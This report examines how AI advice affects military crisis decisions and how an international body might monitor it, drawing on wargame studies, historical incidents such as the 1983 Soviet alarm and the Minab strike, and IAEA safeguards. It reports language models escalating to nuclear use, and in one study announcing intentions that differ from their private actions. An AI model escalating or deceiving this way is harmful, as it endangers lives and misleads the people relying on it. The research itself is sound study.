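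Officials have also discussed such failures in a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through a fictional scenario. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) ran it at five regional meetings in 2025, and its researcher Yasmin Afina reported the results in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026). Participants played officials who had two months to buy three AI systems during an escalating conflict, and each voted for three of ten safeguards per system. For software that advises commanders, they consistently favoured repeated legal reviews, access to information about training and testing, and making the supplier responsible for reliability.

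Review by an independent third party received few votes overall. Participants from Europe and North America were fairly open to it, but those from West Asia and the Middle East gave it almost no votes, and some participants worried about confidentiality. Several participants pointed out that a low rank among ten options doesn't amount to opposition, but an international body that wanted to test military systems could not count on much demand.

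Participants then reviewed an incident in which an AI system first worked as instructed but still had unintended effects, and later malfunctioned. The European and North American meeting ran out of time to do this. At the other meetings, participants worried that users would depend too much on AI when time was short. They suggested suspending the system, retracing how people had reached the decision, and talking to neighbouring states and allies. Some also wanted states to report such incidents internationally so that others could learn from them. Nobody in the exercise took advice from a working AI system, so the exercise shows what officials think about automation bias but doesn't measure how prone they are to it.

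### Models that play a crisis alone

The best-known experiment with models alone is now mainly of historical interest. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models from 2023. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each governed an invented nation for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Simulations began with a neutral scenario, an invasion or a cyberattack, and the researchers ran each combination of model and scenario ten times. Every action had a score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

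None of the models de-escalated significantly over the 14 days. Among those with the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, GPT-3.5 escalated most. Its average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26 in the neutral scenario, and in some runs the score jumped by more than half in a single turn. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used them in 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of their actions, and GPT-4-Base, which lacked that training, used them in about 7 per cent.

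Users can change such results considerably without any technical skill. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small public model. They first lowered the model's "temperature", which controls how random its output is, from 1 to nearly 0. This cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent, from 6.37 to 3.33. Telling the model to write down ideas for de-escalation before each move cut the score by 57 per cent, to 2.76. Giving it a short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8 per cent.

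Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, which is more than an experiment on one model can support. They also didn't measure whether the nations still achieved their aims, so a government that gave way on everything would have scored very well. They chose Mistral-7B as a hard case, expecting it to escalate more than the models in the original study, but its starting score falls within the range of about 4 to 21 for that study's ordinary models.

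The result is still useful to a monitoring body. A few dozen words in the instructions changed the escalation score by more than half, so the body would need to know how a military has set up its software as well as which model it uses.

### What newer models do

Deadlines had a larger effect in simulated nuclear crises with newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options between complete surrender and all-out nuclear war. Twelve games had a stated deadline and nine did not.

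GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, but won six of eight with a deadline. Its median peak on Payne's 1,000-point escalation scale rose from 175 (nuclear posturing) in open-ended games to 900 (beyond a threat of strategic nuclear strikes) in games with a deadline. It crossed the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Claude Sonnet 4 typically peaked at around 850 in both kinds of game.

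An evaluator who tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have wrongly reported that it was restrained. Its opponents made the same mistake. In two games, just before GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear strike, Gemini 3 Flash predicted that it would not, citing its record of not following through on threats. A rival state that relied on a monitoring body's published results could be misled in the same way if the tests left out the conditions of a real crisis.

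Payne's simulation also included something similar to the four-minute alert. With a small probability, it replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one, and only the side that had suffered the accident knew. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of games, and opponents could not tell them from deliberate moves. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war in two games, and in both an accident had raised a lesser nuclear step to the maximum. A monitoring body could adapt this design to test its own usefulness, by telling some players how often accidents happen and seeing whether they respond more calmly than the others.

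The games gave little reason to expect that a crisis would end well. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After one side made a move at the nuclear level, its opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), a larger study, used short questions instead of long games. It tested eight recent American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios written by experts. The researchers varied which country the model was advising. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, some versions also included extra sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and raised a nuclear strike as an option. Each model answered every version five times, for about 380,000 answers in all.

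The share of escalation answers that were nuclear threats or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE 4.5 to 23 per cent for GLM-4.7, both Chinese models. Nearly all were threats, as every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time. The average share was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that such differences are not necessarily bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines. The extra sentences significantly raised the share for three models, by at most 8 percentage points.

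The models' answers also varied between runs. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked such a model once would not know whether it would give the same advice if asked again.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so its results show how much the form of a test matters. Its answers to the short questions are consistent with a rate of nuclear use of at most 2 per cent. If that were the chance on each turn, about one in five games would include nuclear use over 11 turns, the average length of Payne's games with deadlines. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in all of those games. Payne's scenarios were harsher and the accidents in his games made some moves worse, so the difference isn't only due to the format. Even so, a body that used only short questions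 would probably understate what a model does in a long confrontation.

### Models compared with experts

Neither of these newer studies had people play the same scenarios, so they can't show whether the models are more warlike than the officials they might advise. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison, but with models that are now old. The study had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advise the US president in a fictional crisis set in 2026, in which Chinese militia boats confront an American aircraft carrier group near Taiwan. In separate games, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated teams of six players facing the same choices.

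The game had two moves. In the first, teams set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, after reading whether its accuracy was high or low and whether its crew had much or little training. In the second, the weapon had misfired and killed Chinese militia members, and teams had to respond to a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep the status quo.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so by this measure the more capable models were less like the experts. All three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also let the AI weapon pick targets more often. After a restrained first move, human teams acted aggressively in the second move 65 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for GPT-4o's simulated teams.

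The simulated teams were poor imitations of human ones in other ways. Their members made short statements and hardly ever disagreed, even when instructed to argue. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an "aggressive sociopath" did not significantly change the decisions. A monitoring body therefore could not have used these models as a substitute for testing real staffs. Lamparth and colleagues expected newer models to hold better discussions, but doubted that this would make their strategic preferences more predictable.

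Telling teams of human experts that the AI weapon was accurate or inaccurate had no significant effect on their choices, but China's behaviour did. With only 48 teams, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and the information concerned the players' own weapon, not a rival's software. Still, the result suggests that leaders in a crisis may pay little attention to a technical rating, which would limit the effect of a monitoring body's reports on their decisions. An estimate of the chance that an alert is a mistake might influence them more, but none of these experiments tested that.

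### How far the results carry

Results from one model are a poor guide to another. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models differed significantly in how they answered questions about escalation. The country of origin didn't explain this, since the most and least escalatory models were both Chinese. A model's answers on one subject also don't reliably predict its answers on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models on escalation but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than most of the others.

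Patterns can also change between generations of models. Elbaum and Panter describe an earlier benchmark, by Jensen and others, in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. In the 2026 benchmark, most models chose nuclear options least often for the United States. This may not be a real reversal, because the two benchmarks count different things. Still, a government that had planned around the earlier finding would have to recheck it, and a monitoring body would need to repeat its tests with each new version of a model.

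Much less is known about differences between cultures. The aircraft experiment covered nine countries, but its participants were members of the public. The cadets were American, and Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their experts leaned towards a US perspective. Language may also affect the machines' decisions. The 2026 benchmark used only English, and Jensen and colleagues cite a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. A Chinese or Russian staff working in its own language with its own software could differ from all of these samples.

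Few experiments have directly tested the effect of time pressure in crises. The aircraft experiment had short time limits, but the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so its results don't isolate the effect of the limits. Payne's deadlines were part of the story the models read, and gave them fewer turns to win but no less time to compute each move. Each deadline also belonged to a particular scenario, and Payne acknowledges that other features of that scenario may explain some of the deadline's apparent effect. The published accounts of the DASH trials report how fast crews worked but don't compare the same task under short and long limits. The pathology experiment described earlier did make this comparison, with mixed results, but it didn't involve decisions that could start a war.

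A model's behavior alone is also not enough to predict what a team will do with it. In an example with invented numbers, one warning program recommends a needless alert in 20 of every 100 quiet situations, but its mistakes are so crude that officers catch 16 of them, and the team goes on alert needlessly 4 times. A better program makes only 10 such mistakes, but they look plausible and officers catch only 2, so the team goes on alert needlessly 8 times. The second program would rank as safer in a test of the software alone, although the team using it goes on needless alert twice as often.

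Tests of models alone show what kind of advice officers may receive and how much it varies between runs. They can help a monitoring body decide which systems to test first with people.

### What a standard team test would record

An international body could build a standard test around a watch room like the one in the alert case. Small teams of serving or retired officers from several countries would respond to a series of simulated situations in their own languages. Most situations would be quiet, a few would be real attacks, and the software would raise some false alarms. The body would randomly assign teams to work with or without the AI, and to have either two or twenty minutes to decide. It would publish the model's version, instructions and settings, and run the software alone several times on every situation for comparison.

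| What to record | How to calculate it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong advice | Share of wrong recommendations that teams follow after first leaning the other way | Automation bias |
| Acceptance of right advice | Share of right recommendations that teams follow after first leaning the other way | Algorithm aversion, if the share is low |
| Time to decision | Seconds from the first warning to the order | Whether speed helps to tell machine-led alerts from deliberate ones |
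| Correction of false alarms | Share of false alarms that teams dismiss before they act | How often staffs go on alert needlessly |
| Missed attacks | Share of real attacks that teams fail to answer | Whether teams avoid false alarms by ignoring every warning |

To learn a team's initial judgment, the body would have to ask for it before showing the AI's advice, and asking probably makes people more careful. Half the teams should therefore see the advice without being asked first, as they would in a real watch room. The body could estimate how wrong advice affects those teams by comparing their decisions with those of teams that had no AI. To measure how quickly teams carry out deliberate alerts, it would also have to instruct some teams to go on alert as a warning to a rival.

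A short questionnaire would help explain the results. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) provides a questionnaire that could serve as a template, drawn from a game in which a human commander receives suggestions from two AI systems and has 30 seconds per decision. The questionnaire covers how far players trust each system, whether 30 seconds was enough, how demanding the decisions were and what else the AI should have told them. A monitoring body could use such answers to see, for example, whether teams that accept wrong advice trust the machine too much or run out of time.

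The correction rate matters most to foreign analysts. Suppose the software raises a false alarm in 20 of 100 quiet situations. If teams with twenty minutes dismiss 15 of these, they go on alert needlessly in 5 per cent of quiet situations. If teams with two minutes dismiss only 5, the rate is 15 per cent. In the first section's example, analysts began with a 10 per cent chance of attack and expected an attacker to go on alert nine times in ten. With a needless-alert rate of 5 per cent, an alert would raise their estimate to about 67 per cent, but with a rate of 15 per cent it would raise it to only 40 per cent. If the body tested teams only when they had plenty of time, analysts who relied on its figures would overestimate the chance of attack when a hurried staff went on alert.

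The test would also have to be large. If 48 teams, as many as Lamparth and colleagues recruited, each faced one quiet situation and five went on alert needlessly, the true rate of needless alerts could plausibly be from about 5 to 22 per cent. The analysts' estimate of the chance of attack would then lie between 31 and 67 per cent, a range too wide to be very useful. With 400 such decisions and the same share of mistakes, the plausible range for the needless-alert rate would narrow to about 7 to 13 per cent. Each team could supply several decisions, but the body would still need many teams, because the same people tend to make similar decisions.

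## Case reports of human-machine decisions in real operations

Case reports lack the controls of an experiment, but they describe staff who believed the danger was real, while volunteers in a test know that nobody will die if they are wrong. Four cases between 1983 and 2026 show what people did with a machine's information, how long they had, and how much outsiders could later learn about what happened.

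### The Soviet missile alarm, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites signalled that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether an attack was under way. A missile would take about half an hour to arrive, and ground radar would not pick it up for roughly the first 15 minutes. After about five minutes, Petrov reported a false alarm.

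Petrov later explained that he had learned to expect hundreds of missiles in an American first strike, not five. He also distrusted the new system, and no radar had confirmed the launches. Soviet investigators traced the alarm to sunlight reflected from high clouds, which the satellites' sensors had registered as missile exhaust.

The incident became public in the early 1990s, when Yuri Votintsev, the retired general who had commanded Soviet missile defences, described it. Most of what is known about Petrov's reasoning comes from interviews he gave years afterwards. It's uncertain whether he prevented a war, as popular accounts often claim, because he could not launch anything himself and his superiors might have waited for radar even if he had passed the alarm on. But he did reject a warning that the system had given its highest confidence rating, because it didn't match his own idea of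 what a real attack would look like.

### The *Vincennes* and Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The ship's Aegis combat system, which combines radar and other data, correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed and picked up its civilian identification code. But crew members told the captain that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship. The airliner did not answer the crew's radio warnings. By the Pentagon's account, the captain had 3 minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The ship shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

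The Navy's investigators, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, played back the data Aegis had recorded and found that the system had worked as designed. An operator had left a code reader aimed at the airport, where it apparently picked up the signal of a military aircraft. The ship's large screens did not show altitude, so the crew had to compare successive figures on a smaller display to see whether the aircraft was climbing. Fogarty concluded that stress had probably led the crew to fit the data to the attack they expected. They had reason to expect one because they had received intelligence warnings of F-14s at the airport, and an Iraqi jet had killed 37 sailors on USS *Stark* the year before.

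O'Connor (2026) recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that later investigations also blamed mistakes by overwhelmed personnel. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, had tracked the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat.

The Pentagon first announced that the aircraft had been descending and was outside the civilian air corridor. The Navy corrected both points in under seven weeks by publishing a censored version of Fogarty's report, but the US government did not acknowledge until the early 1990s that the *Vincennes* had been in Iranian waters. A monitoring body that relied on official statements would have been wrong about all three facts until the government corrected them.

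### Patriot missiles in Iraq, 2003

American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. On 23 March 2003, a battery's computer classified a British Tornado returning to base as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery also sent an automatic radio query, which friendly aircraft answer with a code, but got no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

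On 2 April, Patriot equipment displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers made ready without realising that the battery was set to fire automatically. The battery fired and hit a US Navy F/A-18.

A British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado reported in May 2004 that the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad, because they covered missiles worldwide and not just those Iraq might have. The battery's crew had trained to recognise generic threats but not false alarms. They also lacked the communications equipment that would have given them a wider picture of the air traffic. The Tornado's own identification equipment had probably failed.

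In January 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, said that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The query system had also performed poorly in many earlier exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

The board noted that allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while only nine enemy missiles threatened defended areas. If the software had classified 99.9 per cent of friendly aircraft correctly (an invented figure) and each sortie had passed one battery once, it would still have labelled 41 friendly aircraft as missiles. Even if it had also identified all nine enemy missiles, more than four in five of its missile labels would have been wrong, and a crew that knew only the accuracy figure would have trusted them far too much.

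### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from the Maven Smart System, the targeting software described earlier.

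The building had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and American records still treated it as part of the base. Who or what put it on the target list is disputed. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officers and people familiar with the campaign said the compound probably came from a list that the United States had compiled over decades. Analysts had missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite pictures, along with public information about the school. By this account, the military mainly used AI to find unknown or moving targets.

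The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes a contrary preliminary assessment by Central Command, the American headquarters for the region, that the school had been "added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision". Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The two versions may be compatible, because software that draws on old records can recommend an old entry. A recommendation from Maven would therefore not show that the mistake began with Maven.

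In July, sources told CNN that before the Minab school strike, senior commanders had bypassed alerts that their intelligence was badly out of date, for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets. If so, the commanders gave a machine's output too little weight.

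Albergotti's sources said that reviewers normally check such targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, though many reviewers share the work. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to confirm that targets are military. The time pressure at Minab came from the attackers' own schedule, whereas in the three earlier cases people had to respond within minutes to something that seemed to be approaching.

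Press reports in September on an unreleased Pentagon review listed several causes of a deadly US strike. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) lists outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on an AI system. Its headline mentions only the AI system, which the list does not justify. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) adds old satellite pictures.

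Maven also ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said in June that "we don't know exactly how these models were used", but that a human had made the final decision, as Anthropic's policy requires. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) objected that someone who doesn't know how the military used the model cannot know whether the military followed the policy. The objection is sound, and it also applies to outside monitors, since even the developer could not see what the model had contributed. Reports also differ on what Claude ordinarily does in Maven. The Next Web writes that Maven uses Claude and other tools to generate and rank targets, whereas The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

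Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that within a week of the strike, analysts had completed two stages of a standard damage review, which indicated that the United States was responsible. A general from outside Central Command submitted an investigation report in April, and the command kept it. By early July, nobody had ordered the usual third stage, a full review of the intelligence. Sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike, but a US official told Cohen that the general's inquiry was meant to replace the third stage.

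Amnesty International USA noted that the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a bill that would limit the defence secretary's travel funds until the Pentagon released the findings. In October, Bloomberg reported that officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections (cited in DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). O'Connor wrote on 26 November, after the 3 November elections, that the findings were still unreleased.

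### How much a capability report would have explained

The table shows what readers would still have needed if a monitoring body had published an accurate account of what each machine could do.

| Case | What the machine got wrong | What else explains the outcome | First official account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet alarm, 1983 | Sensors registered sunlight as missile exhaust | Petrov's idea of a real attack, and his distrust of a new system | About ten years later, from a retired general |
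| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Little, though its screens made altitude hard to follow | Stress, a gunfight under way and an attack the crew expected | Under seven weeks |
| Patriot, 2003 | It classified an aircraft as a missile and displayed a missile that did not exist | Training to trust the software, firing rules and missing communications | About 14 months for the Tornado |
| Minab, 2026 | Disputed | Old records, bypassed warnings and haste | None after nine months |

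Capability data would have explained much of the Patriot losses, since exercises had already shown that the query system was weak. They would have explained the 1983 alarm but not the calm response to it. They would have explained almost nothing about the *Vincennes*, where the crew's reports contradicted correctly recorded data. On most accounts, they would have explained little about Minab.

The best-known figure about Maven could have misled foreign analysts. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 show that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in bad conditions, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. The school was a fixed site that old records had mislabelled, but an analyst with only those numbers might have guessed that software had misidentified it in an image. The name Maven also covers more than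 one product. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes the platform on which officers plan strikes from the wider Maven programme, which includes separate work on automated target recognition.

A monitoring body would have learned more by asking whether crews practise with false alarms, whether the display shows that an aircraft is climbing, whether a battery can fire without a further order, and how old a target record may be before someone has to check it again. The answers would help analysts estimate the rate of needless alerts. For the *Vincennes* and the Patriots, the answers are public only because governments published inquiries, and even the fastest took weeks. Such reports can improve the rates that analysts use in the next crisis, but they will not be available while a crisis is under way.

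A monitor without access can do less. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. It logged the Minab school attack as an AI incident based on a news article, although its entry, *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026), describes the exact use of AI as uncertain. The entry is marked as AI-generated and reports that AI may have been involved, which was already in the news.

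Even a correct explanation may not calm a rival. In *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a set of policy briefs that Erskine collected, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks warns that adversaries may forgive human error more readily than machine error. Analysts who learn that software triggered a rival's alert would have less reason to see the alert as a threat, but their leaders might still be angry that the rival had left such a decision to a machine. Deeks also urges states to review AI errors openly, on the model of inquiries into civilian casualties, though the Minab case reflects poorly on such inquiries.

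### Whether AI could have helped

Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes are more hopeful in the same collection. They argue that AI could help leaders in a nuclear crisis exercise "security dilemma sensibility", which means being open to the possibility that the other side is acting out of fear and that one's own actions helped cause it. AI could search historical and current data for patterns that human analysts overlook, while people would supply the emotional understanding and build trust face to face. Wheeler and Holmes warn that leaders who rely too much on data may neglect that personal contact.

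The *Vincennes* case gives their argument some support. The ship's data contradicted the crew's reports, and a program that compared the two and announced that the aircraft was climbing might have saved the airliner. Central Command seems to have drawn a similar lesson from Minab, because it has expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. But if CNN's sources are right, commanders there went ahead despite warnings they already had, which is a problem a better program cannot fix.

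Wheeler and Holmes support their case with thought experiments on the Cuban Missile Crisis and on Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that some Soviet officials may have thought was cover for an attack. Thought experiments can't show how frightened leaders would treat an AI's advice. At the time of Able Archer, the KGB was already using a computer model to judge whether the United States was gaining a decisive advantage. According to an American intelligence review from 1990, declassified in 2015, the model rated Soviet power at 45 per cent of American power by 1984, well below the 60 per cent that Soviet analysts considered safe. Like the AI that Wheeler and Holmes propose, the KGB's model searched a mass of data for patterns, but its designers had built it to look for danger. An AI adviser could reinforce a government's fears as easily as it could make the government more sensitive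 to its rival's fears.

Benjamin Zala, who also contributed to the collection, would restrict how governments use AI-assisted warning data, giving priority to tasks such as working out how to evade an incoming attack and detecting anomalies for arms control verification. This seems safer for early warning, where a false alarm in 1983 was reported with high confidence.

### The people who fit machines into staffs

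Much of what went wrong in 1988 and 2003 was in the connection between the machine and its users. *Vincennes* officers could not easily see a change in altitude, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no link to the wider air picture. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) studies the people responsible for such connections, the "integrators" who work between the developers of an AI system and the officers or politicians who use it. They help to specify the system, fit it alongside other sources of intelligence, train the users and plan for shutting it down if it fails. After an accident, people tend to blame the design or the user, and so overlook the integrators' work.

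Müller and colleagues argue that users who have not learned a code's limits can defeat it even when its developers rightly regard it as secure. One of their examples is the Japanese navy in the Second World War. It reused codewords for locations, which helped American codebreakers discover in 1942 that it planned to attack Midway. A year later it sent Admiral Yamamoto's full travel plan in code, and American pilots used it to shoot him down.

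A monitoring body would therefore benefit from questioning integrators. Their specifications, training courses and shutdown plans would show how staff are supposed to work with the software. A state might share a summary of these more readily than records of actual operations, though a summary would not show whether staff follow the rules.

Müller and colleagues also explain why advice on going to war is harder to judge than a code. When a code fails, the enemy reads the message and acts on it. But if a government attacks first because software interpreted troop movements as preparation for an invasion, nobody can find out afterwards, even through an inquiry like Fogarty's, whether the invasion would have come.

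### Alarms that leave no record

The cases therefore over-represent mistakes that someone could check, as when no missiles arrived in 1983 and the aircraft in 1988 turned out to be an airliner. They also became known because they ended badly or nearly did, so they can't be used to estimate how often such mistakes happen. Three of the four are American, partly because American officials, journalists and legislators make so much information public. No comparable public record exists for China. The first three cases involved no modern AI. People still misread displays and expect attacks, but they may trust a fluent language model differently from a radar track.

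Ordinary false alarms would be more useful for estimating rates, and staffs do record them. In 1980, Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported that the American warning system had produced 147 false alarms in 18 months that were serious enough for officers to assess whether an attack was under way. Officers dismissed them all, but a foreign analyst would have noticed few of them and so could not have known how often American staffs caught a machine's mistakes. A monitoring body could ask member states for such totals, which reveal less than an account of any single alarm, but it would have to trust them to count honestly.

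## The record of nuclear monitoring: the IAEA and the test-ban network

The IAEA asks states to count their own nuclear material, and its inspectors can then recount it. The CTBTO, which runs the network that detects nuclear tests, doesn't need states to declare anything, because a large explosion shakes the ground far beyond the country that sets it off. Both organisations' findings have figured in crises between states.

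### How safeguards work

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear powers. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The state then declares all its nuclear material and describes every facility that handles it, including the layout and the route the material takes. Operators keep an inventory of the material, and the state regularly reports what has entered and left each part of a facility and what remains there.

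Inspectors check that the building matches the description, compare the operator's books with the state's reports, and count, weigh and sample the material. They leave seals on containers and cameras in storage areas so they can tell on the next visit whether anyone has opened or moved anything. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge", and without it inspectors have to measure the material again.

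IAEA inspectors also wipe surfaces with cloths and send them to laboratories, where a few microscopic particles can reveal that a plant has enriched uranium further than the state declared. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. In 2023, the IAEA carried out 3,136 verifications in the field, checked 26,000 seals, maintained 1,376 cameras, and collected 600 environmental samples.

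The IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation* distinguishes three streams of information: what the state declares, what inspectors find, and everything else, including open sources and material from third parties. Analysts look for contradictions within and between these streams. Third parties can include national intelligence services, so the agency sometimes depends on governments that have their own disputes with the state under inspection.

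The IAEA draws a conclusion about each state once a year. For a state with only a comprehensive safeguards agreement, it can conclude only that the material the state declared remained in peaceful use. Many states have also accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. For these states, the agency can draw a "broader conclusion" that there is also no sign of undeclared material. For 2024, the IAEA drew conclusions for 175 of the 190 states with safeguards, but drew the broader conclusion for only 75.

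The IAEA can also report that it was unable to reach a conclusion. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the agency could not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine in 2025 because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from some material, but it found nothing to suggest a weapons effort. Such a report makes it harder for other governments to treat missing evidence as proof of guilt.

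If inspectors can't resolve a serious problem, the director general reports it to the agency's Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. Their governments vote on how to respond to the inspectors' evidence. They can find a state in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council.

### How much material matters, and how soon

Because a nuclear weapon needs a minimum amount of one of a few materials, inspectors can define their job precisely. The IAEA calls the amount from which a state might be able to make one weapon a "significant quantity". This amount allows for losses in manufacture, so it is larger than the physical minimum. For example, the significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kilograms, but the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6.

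The agency also estimates how long a prepared state would need to turn each material into weapon parts. An older edition of its glossary, from 2001, gives the time within which inspectors aim to detect a diversion in states without the broader conclusion.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
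| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more) in a pure compound | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites a guideline that detection time should roughly match conversion time, which is the time needed to turn nuclear material into weapon parts. Detection can take longer than conversion for the most dangerous materials. A state that diverted plutonium metal just after an inspection could have the parts ready before the next one, although it would still have to assemble the weapon.

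Inspectors seldom check every container. Suppose a store holds 100 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium each, so a thief would have to empty four to get a significant quantity. Checking 44 containers at random gives a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the emptied containers, while checking six gives about a 20 per cent chance. These probabilities are the 2001 glossary's standards for "high" and "low" detection.

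Plutonium that flows through pipes and tanks is harder to track. Inspectors use a balance for "material unaccounted for":

unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that reprocesses used fuel might start the year with 50 kilograms of plutonium, receive 800, ship 785 and end with 57. That leaves 50 + 800 − 785 − 57 = 8 kilograms unaccounted for, which is exactly one significant quantity. But the IAEA expects measurement errors at such plants to have a standard deviation of about 1 per cent, which for 800 kilograms is also 8 kilograms. A gap of that size could easily arise when nobody has taken anything.

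The agency usually accepts a false alarm rate of 5 per cent or less. If errors follow a normal distribution, it should raise an alarm only when the gap exceeds about 13 kilograms. At that threshold, accounting would detect a theft of 8 kilograms only about one time in four, and the chance of detection would reach 90 per cent only if a thief took about 23 kilograms. In a plant that handled only 80 kilograms a year, the same method would almost certainly detect a loss of 8 kilograms. Large plants therefore also need cameras, seals and frequent visits.

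Governments can learn from these calculations how often an accounting alarm will be false and how much material could be missing despite a clean result. The analysts in the four-minute alert case need comparable rates for staffs that use AI, but needless alerts have no natural unit of measurement, as plutonium does in kilograms.

### Iraq: correct about the wrong material

Iraq was a member of the NPT, and in the 1980s inspectors regularly checked its declared reactors and fuel and found everything in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were trying to enrich uranium in undeclared buildings, including some at Tuwaitha, the nuclear centre the inspectors were visiting.

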